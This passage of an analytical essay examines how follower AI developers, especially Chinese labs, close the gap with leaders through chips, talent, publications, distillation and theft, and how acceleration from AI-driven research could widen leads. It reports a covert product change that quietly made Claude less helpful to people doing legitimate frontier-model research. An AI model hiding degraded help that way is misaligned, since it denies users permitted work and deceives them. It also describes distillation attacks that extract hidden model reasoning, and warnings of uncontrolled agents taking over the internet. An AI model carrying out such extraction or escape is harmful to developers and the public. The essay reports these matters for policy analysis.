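Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs, but the follower still needs some. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, the copy scored 72.6 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter copy scored 28.9 percent. IFP concludes that limits on chips also limit distillation, since a follower that has the compute only for small models learns less from a large one.

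RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can build strong models with few chips because export controls hold back a whole industry more easily than they stop an individual training run. A Chinese company can still gather enough chips for one good model, but that leaves it fewer for experiments and for serving customers, and other Chinese companies are competing for the same supply.

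Most of China's compute depends on American chips. IFP estimates that America and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that America has access to only about ten times as much. It attributes the smaller gap in access to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud rental.

80,000 Hours considers rental the biggest of these channels. American rules have stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but have not stopped those companies from renting the same chips in foreign data centres. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. The White House says Moonshot used cloud services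 in Thailand to train Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's newest chips.

The American government tightened the rules on renting in 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia and the company Megaspeed. By November, according to Tom's Hardware, data centres in the region had capacity they could not fill, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. These are early signs that the limits work. Earlier restrictions also had quick effects. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia and Malaysia began to require export permits. The effect on the lag will probably take longer to appear, since companies can keep releasing models they trained before the rules changed.

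Chinese chips are a limited substitute for Nvidia's for now. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia lists 50 quadrillion for its Rubin R200 when running models. Large training runs also use thousands of chips that have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's network for linking chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, although it was catching up. DeepSeek is nevertheless moving its software to Huawei's chips. The move will take time now but would protect it from further American restrictions.

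IFP argues that much tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold, adding several months to the lead. It thinks that combining them with measures against distillation could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. At a little over three months per doubling of compute, going from tenfold to a hundredfold would add about 11 months, so the claim is consistent with IFP's other estimate. These gains would require every measure to succeed, and Chinese companies have so far found ways around the rules.

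### Researchers who can use what they learn

A follower needs people who understand what the leader has done. In their 1990 paper "Absorptive Capacity", the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the company already knows, so doing research helps it learn from other people's discoveries as well as make its own. A company that stops doing research may not notice which of its rivals' ideas are worth copying.

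A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. A follower can learn to imitate a leading model's reasoning from its answers, but Epoch AI notes that the follower will probably also have to build simulated environments and train its own model by trial and error. That takes engineers who know how to run such training.

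More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number now stay there to work. But American companies can outbid Chinese ones. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. That is about twice as much even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, though Noahpinion warns that the Trump administration could squander this advantage by driving these researchers out.

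Chinese laboratories might also make up for their shortage of chips with better ideas, an argument Anson Ho considers in Epoch AI's study of companies with little compute. Scarcity forces researchers to be efficient, and DeepSeek has invented well-known methods for using less memory and training more cheaply. A company with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails, while a leader about to spend billions has reason to stick with methods it knows.

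Ho still thinks companies with more compute are more likely to innovate faster. They can run more experiments, including the large ones that show whether an idea works at scale, and they probably have the best researchers. Some ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, also save more compute in larger training runs. The transformer came from Google, and the first reasoning model came from OpenAI.

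However, scaling01 found that the leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than the American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. Better ideas could explain this, but so could copying, training aimed at well-known tests, or the comparison's focus on the two Chinese companies that grew fastest. Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot reach the frontier, but he doesn't rule it out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

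These measurements describe a country with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and a large share of the world's AI researchers, so they are a poor guide for a government that has neither and plans to wait for the leaders' breakthroughs.

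## How breakthroughs reach followers, and whether leaders can stop it

A follower can read a leader's papers, see that an approach works, hire the leader's staff, buy the same training material later, train on the leader's answers (distillation), or steal. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind someone to reduce wind resistance. Most public debate is about distillation, which American companies can at least partly measure. The other channels are harder to measure, and leaders have little control over some of them.

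### What leaders still publish

Followers can learn a new method as soon as a paper describing it is published. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer gave later developers of language models a basic design for free.

Leaders have since become more guarded. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*, only OpenAI staff with prior approval could discuss o1, the company's first reasoning model, in shared areas. The company also moved sensitive technology to offline computers and controlled access to its offices with fingerprint scans.

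"Publishing" a model can now mean very different things. A system card reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and it can be very long without showing a rival how to build the model. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. An open-weight release provides the finished model but not necessarily the training data or code, as Taboga (2026) explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. A company may also release a model to only a few customers. Anthropic did this at first with Mythos, which let it watch how they used the model, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*.

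Some companies have moved away from open weights and others toward them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open weights in July 2024, but by April 2026 Epoch AI described the company as backing away from them, with a plan to release open versions of its next models eventually. Alibaba had also begun to keep more models closed. Baidu moved toward open weights after DeepSeek published R1, its open-weight reasoning model, and American laboratories released some open-weight models of their own. These are individual decisions rather than a count of papers, but they suggest that the leaders now reveal less about their methods, while several followers reveal a lot.

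### The news that something works

A breakthrough can help rivals even if the leader explains nothing, because it shows them that the effort is worth making. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954.

Suppose there are ten possible ways to solve a problem, and at most one works. Each costs $10 million to test, and a solution is worth $200 million. A laboratory that sees a 30 percent chance that any of them works should not start, because the first test has a 3 percent chance of success, worth $6 million on average. If a rival then shows that one of the ten works, the first test is worth $20 million, and the laboratory can expect to spend $55 million before it succeeds. If it also learns which one works, it spends only $10 million. A leader that hides its method prevents its rivals from saving that $45 million,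 but any public demonstration gives them reason to start looking.

The reproduction of AlphaFold 2 came close to a pure case of followers knowing that a breakthrough was possible without knowing exactly how it was done. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. On 30 November 2020, the organisers of the CASP prediction contest announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. DeepMind outlined its approach but did not yet publish a full paper or its code.

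A group led by Minkyung Baek and David Baker at the University of Washington set out to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and described it in June 2021, within seven months of the announcement. Its predictions were almost as accurate as AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind's full paper and the Washington group's both appeared in journals on 15 July.

Baker's laboratory had to design the network itself. It tried several designs and settled on one that processes the protein chain, the distances between its parts and its three-dimensional shape together. The laboratory could get its data from a public database of known protein structures, and it had worked on the problem for over twenty years. AlphaFold 2 was also tiny compared with a frontier language model, so a university could afford to train a rival.

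### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models were a larger test of the same effect. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1. It said it had used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. It did not explain the training in detail and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek and Alibaba previewed their own reasoning models in November, and Google did so in December. DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's preview. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, judges R1 broadly level with o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's preview.

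DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on compute for R1's reinforcement learning and $5.6 million on compute for the pre-trained model it was built on, not counting earlier research and experiments. Taboga notes that later analyses questioned how cheap the model was. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is partly a guess.

DeepSeek already had a strong pre-trained model and its own reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, but it still had to work out what OpenAI had not disclosed. Beren says the hard parts for any developer are creating a wide range of practice tasks, designing checks that the model cannot exploit, and keeping a large training run working. DeepSeek trained one version using tasks with checkable answers and no examples of reasoning to imitate. That version learned to reason, though Beren describes it as less efficient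 and slightly odd compared with a model that starts from examples.

In January 2025 David Sacks told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its model with knowledge distilled from OpenAI's models (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). Developers may also train on other models' output unintentionally. Microsoft said that its reasoning model learned to reason from scratch, but Beren doubts that the company removed all of other models' reasoning from its training data, because so much of it is now on the internet.

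R1's release also ended the advantage OpenAI had from hiding its method, because one follower, DeepSeek, had worked out something similar and chose to publish it along with the model's weights. Other developers could now read how to train such a model. They could also train directly on R1's reasoning, which the model displayed in full. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough for this.

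### People and training material

Some knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an important training secret may fit in a few sentences, or even one, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer or country to another. A new employer can use what a recruit knows almost at once, although knowledge of one generation of models loses value when the next arrives.

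Leaders also gain when researchers move. Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, and the many who leave universities for the richest companies. California does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so a company there can hold former staff to confidentiality but cannot stop them from joining a rival. It can pay people more to stay, or share its secrets with fewer of them, as OpenAI did with o1, but this secrecy also stops its own researchers from learning from one another.

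Suppliers later resell the leaders' training material to followers at a lower price because they want more customers. A leader could buy exclusive rights, but it would have to compensate the supplier for lost sales. If a set of material costs the leader $1 million and the supplier expects to sell it later to ten followers for $100,000 each, exclusive rights would double the price. The leader would have to pay this for every set, and another supplier might still sell something similar.

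*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's industry for producing training material as relatively underdeveloped and infers that Chinese developers may rely on distillation instead. Beren replies that China has plenty of experts who could write this material, and that developers use other models' answers because doing so is far cheaper. In Beren's view, American companies also distil, but from people, by paying firms such as Scale and Mercor billions for experts to write down how they solve problems.

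### What distillation passes on

In 2015, Google researchers described the original form of distillation, a way to transfer what a large model has learned to a smaller one. A training picture normally comes with one label, such as "dog". A large model's answer might be 90 percent dog, 9 percent wolf and 1 percent cat, and a smaller model trained on that answer also learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf.

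A developer that distils a rival's language model usually collects the text it writes, not the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. According to CNAS, the stronger model can write practice problems and answers, set out its reasoning step by step, clean up other training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts. Grading matters more as tasks get harder, because almost any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether someone has correctly converted a large program into another programming language.

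None of this reproduces the whole model. Toner explains that distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of training, but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so quickly.

Long tasks are especially hard to learn by imitation. The examples show what to do after the stronger model's own earlier steps. Eventually the weaker model makes a mistake that the stronger one would not have made, and the examples may not cover the situation that follows. The table shows the effect for a model that gets 99 percent of steps right. In the last column, the model also notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes.

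| Length of task | Success if it never repairs a mistake | Success if it repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 99% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 steps | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

A model can learn to recover from mistakes by making its own in training and finding out what fixes them. This is one reason Beren thinks the largest gains come from a model's own practice, which another model's answers can't replace. Those answers are useful earlier, when a new model fails so often that it has few successes to learn from.

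When a leader's model writes software, developers can see it edit files and run tests, even if its reasoning stays hidden. ChinaTalk argues that this gives followers long sequences of useful actions to learn from. CNAS expects the value of distillation to differ greatly between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million, but nobody has published a measurement of the difference.

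### The disclosures of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. ChinaTalk gives a larger figure for Alibaba from September, which may overlap with the June figure.

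| Disclosed in 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million |

Distillation is also fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

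The amounts varied enormously between companies. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It concludes that each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used when it trained R1 to imitate good answers. But if the tokens are divided in proportion to the exchanges, MiniMax collected roughly 20 to 50 times that amount, and DeepSeek collected only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than it had used for R1.

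OpenAI reported a smaller campaign from July, in which more than 4,000 accounts made 16,000 requests for its models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the campaign but said the requests had not necessarily succeeded. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days.

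On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an "industrial scale". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had taken billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called the effort "systematic".

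Beijing rejected the accusations as unfounded and said many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. China's embassy in Washington had responded to an earlier accusation by saying Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

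Beijing is right that distillation is common. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Elon Musk's company xAI has distilled OpenAI's models, and Nvidia built its latest Nemotron models largely by distilling Chinese open-weight ones. But the American complaint is about unauthorised access. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made this distinction to The Korea Times and said the allegations are still contested. The companies identified the alleged culprits from their own records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

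The disclosures show how much companies collected but not how much they gained. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions against the companies, concede that the gain is unclear, because another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training and do not always improve the result. CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market would be unlikely to make the effort if they gained nothing. That argument is persuasive up to a point, but it is also consistent with Beren's view, because cheap training material is worth collecting even if a company could manage without it. A clean test would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the data.

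### The autumn defences

American companies mainly protect their models' reasoning. A final answer may leave out most of the steps that led to it, so a record of those steps is better training material than the answer alone.

Anthropic announced on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 percent (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The company limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, blocks requests that look like attempts to extract it, and bans or restricts repeat offenders. It estimates that the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate uses. Anthropic can only count the harvesting it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller.

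OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports a laboratory test. OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover reasoning that its models had produced for an earlier request. The attackers succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. In a second test, on reasoning from the request in progress, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). These are large improvements, but real attackers may try methods that OpenAI's did not.

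Followers can still distill a model when they cannot steal its reasoning, and another OpenAI experiment suggests how much they can learn that way. The company trained two copies of the same model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a user sees, including a summary of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested. With less computing power, the copy that saw the summary did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting reasoning can limit how much cyber ability passes to a copy, but a follower with good training of its own may recover much of what it loses by not seeing the exact reasoning.

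If distillation is worth as many months as the Institute for Progress estimates, a lasting cut of 90 percent or more should lengthen the lag. The effect would appear only in models that followers train after October, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

### Theft

A follower that stole a finished model would have its abilities without needing the researchers, months of work or money it took to train, and could build on it. Toner says a leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model for many users would still take a lot of chips.

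The cases Toner cites involve know-how and data, not a finished leading model. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking large amounts of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, much of it probably usable for training. Unlike stolen training data, stolen chip designs are of limited use without an advanced factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates nearly all of those.

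A leader can do more to prevent theft than to close most other channels, and doing so costs honest customers little. Toner cites a 2024 RAND study that found companies could make many security improvements immediately, while others would need years of investment.

### What closing a channel costs

Defences against distillation affect customers much more, because the leader is trying to stop people from learning from a product it sells. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. If Anthropic's error rate applies to individual requests, a business that sends a million could have up to 1,000 blocked by mistake. Developers who build software on Claude also have to allow for a rule that only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a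 linked account, can reuse it. Anthropic says people who use its own applications don't need to change anything.

Stronger measures would disrupt business more. Wildeford and Bearman want companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, which would delay every new customer. Many businesses also reach American models through cloud companies, some of which promise never to show customers' questions and answers to the model's developer. CNAS points out that this promise may hide distillation. A cloud company that dropped it would lose one of its main selling points, and it has less reason than the developer to stop distillation, because it also offers Chinese open-weight models.

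Secret defences can damage trust. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it made Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and users could not tell when this was happening. This could have affected researchers doing legitimate work on training methods. Anthropic soon apologised, in a statement that Willison reprinted, and called the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". It had chosen them because people can test visible safeguards for weaknesses, so visible ones take longer to make robust.

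Open science depends on the same access. Academics routinely distil commercial models in their research, and Toner says that most people consider this legitimate if the academics are not building a competing product. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, used both open and closed models to build its Olmo models, which outsiders use to study how language models work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the leading developers' industry body, aims to counter copying without discouraging authorised distillation, but a company often cannot tell from the requests alone who is asking or why.

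A leader can also stop publishing its methods without losing many sales. But other researchers then can't check and improve its work, and a follower that finds the same method may publish it anyway, as DeepSeek did. Toner warns against using trade secrets to justify hiding everything. Governments and the public mainly need test results, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking them safe, and how far it has automated its own research, and very little of that would help a rival build a model.

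## When a late arrival cannot catch up

Hiding methods and blocking distillation can lengthen a follower's lag, but a leader might pull away without restricting what followers can learn from it, if it made new discoveries faster than its earlier ones spread. That could happen if its own models sped up its research.

### How a steady lag becomes a lasting one

When AI does a large share of a laboratory's coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives a possible sequence in which each successive two years' worth of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the industry's term for AI that builds its own successors.) Suppose a leader follows this sequence and a follower makes the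 same progress six months later.

| Month | Leader's progress so far, in years at the old pace | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 22.5 | 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but by the last row the leader has made more than half of its progress in the last six months, and the follower has none of those gains yet.

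If progress then hit a ceiling, the follower would reach it six months after the leader and might lose little. The lag becomes permanent if the leader uses those months to do something the follower can't undo, or if the follower loses the ability to keep up. The example assumes the follower can absorb discoveries as fast as the leader makes them, which favors the follower on the second point.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

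The most detailed outside evidence that this has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

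METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's staff wrote that they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Their main public evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

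Outsiders could not see much of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. From the public models alone, thezvi notes, a reader could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had not otherwise changed. A follower that measures its lag against public releases could therefore miss the start of an acceleration.

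METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The timing also suggests AI, because the speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

Anthropic staff using the company's strongest internal model gave a much larger figure, estimating on average that they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People judge their own productivity poorly, and coding faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner, so a twelvefold gain in personal output could easily go with a doubling in progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated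 that such an increase implies more than a doubling of a researcher's output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently, according to Rodriguez. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If scores used to rise by 15 points a year, and the big run accounted for 7.5 of last year's 28.5-point rise, the underlying pace was 21 points a year. That is 1.4 times the old pace, which is the figure Ord reaches. The distinction matters to a follower because a faster pace widens the gap every month, whereas a single jump widens it only once.

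METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, in which case part of its acceleration came from successful following. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and were never the main evidence.

That reply is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Followers now know that acceleration is possible, but Anthropic is trying to keep them from learning how it works.

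### The companies' own measurements

Anthropic rates how much of its AI research Claude does, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude completed most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision. It had not reached full autonomy in any area.

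OpenAI's evidence also supports this but suggests a smaller effect. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished alone rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks for the agents. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

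OpenAI also asked where the main ideas in its recent models came from. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Post-training researchers still credited people with every idea they named.

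*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17 percent faster, and the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. The acceleration may be much stronger at one leader than at the other, or the measurements may not be good enough to compare them.

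### Whether chips would hold a leader back

AI researchers would still need computing power for their experiments, however many there were. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI systems multiply the number of researchers by a thousand, each as good as the best human, while compute stays the same. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast. If every tenfold increase in researchers had the same proportional effect, each would make progress about 2.9 times as fast.

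With a 25-fold speed-up, a year of progress at the old pace would still take only about two weeks, and a follower six months behind would be missing more than 12 years of such progress. So even if a shortage of compute made the acceleration far smaller than expected from the number of AI researchers, a follower could still be too far behind to catch up.

METR found no evidence that limits in compute, data or algorithms would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

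Compute limits also hurt followers more than leaders. A country with few chips but many skilled researchers can partly make up for the shortage, but this helps less once leaders can run AI researchers on their chips. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in human talent would barely matter during a rapid acceleration in AI progress. But it thinks China would be in a strong position if the acceleration came only in the 2030s, because by then China might make large numbers of advanced chips itself.

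### Using the leader's model to overtake it

Parker Whitfill has questioned whether self-improvement would protect a lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower could take GPT-8, use it to train GPT-9, and be ahead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The price of such help is currently modest. If a follower's 200 researchers each used as much as OpenAI's median researcher, the follower would pay about $175 million a year at list prices. Even if they matched the top 10% of OpenAI's users, who each use more than $23,000 worth a day, it would pay about $1.7 billion a year, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training models in 2025.

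But the leader doesn't have to sell GPT-8. It could use the model internally and release weaker general models, narrow tools or finished products made with it. It could also cap how much outsiders use GPT-8, especially if research takes a lot of compute. Leaders already do some of this. Anthropic had three unreleased models when METR visited, and in June it briefly made Claude worse at helping people build frontier language models.

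Delaying a model's release is enough by itself to put followers further behind as research speeds up. If a leader holds a model back for six months while progressing at twice the old pace, the model is a year of old-pace progress out of date when followers receive it. At eight times the old pace, it is four years of such progress out of date. By the time a follower starts on GPT-9, the leader may have finished it and several successors.

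A leader that holds models back loses sales, which it needs to pay for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough that whichever withheld its best model could lose customers to the other. Whitfill's argument is therefore strongest while several leaders compete for customers, and weakens if one pulls far ahead or governments restrict sales. A follower could also steal GPT-8, but it would need chips to run it. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, roughly estimates that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as the public does.

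### A year ahead, and then what?

In 2024 Gwern asked supporters of racing what would happen next if they won and had AGI a year, or at most two, before China. Other countries would know that AGI was possible and could borrow, steal or imitate it. As Larks records, Gwern suggested that the leader could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China deployed its own AGIs. Gwern argued that anyone without a plan for that year had no reason to race.

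People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage give two main reasons why a late arrival could not catch up. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, summarises them in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. The leader might cripple its rival's military command through cyber-attacks, or its AI might keep improving itself until nobody could close the scientific gap. Wang doubts both, because Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow unless the advantage is decisive immediately.

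Cyber-attacks on that scale have become easier to imagine since Gwern wrote. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of uncontrolled AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He was describing an accident. A government might attempt something similar on purpose, but it would still have to expect retaliation from a nuclear-armed country.

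Self-improvement offers a better reply to Gwern, who imagined a rival reaching the same AGI a year later. If research runs at 25 times the old pace, the leader will by then have made what used to be 25 years of progress, so it will have gained from that year even if it did nothing else with it. At twice the old pace, which is METR's estimate, the leader will be only two years further on, and Gwern's question mostly still stands.

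### Four years behind with the bomb

The United States has had a monopoly on a decisive weapon before. It tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American intelligence had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But it still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium itself. Chips are a similar obstacle for latecomers in AI.

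American leaders faced a question much like Gwern's during their four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons. In 1946 they proposed through the United Nations to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Some Americans argued for attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but the government did not attack. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and its monopoly did not stop Moscow from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948.

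Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute article, points out that being first to build the atomic bomb mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had done so. It is less clear that coming second mattered much in the Cold War. On this view, the value of a lead depends on whether the rivals are already fighting for survival.

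The nuclear case is encouraging for followers, but it differs importantly from AI. An atomic bomb doesn't help design the next one, and a Soviet bomb could destroy a city as well as an American one, so the Soviet Union only had to reach a fixed level to deter an attack. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, a follower four years behind would be twelve doublings behind, and the leader's models could complete tasks about 4,000 times as long.

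### Customers, data and denied access

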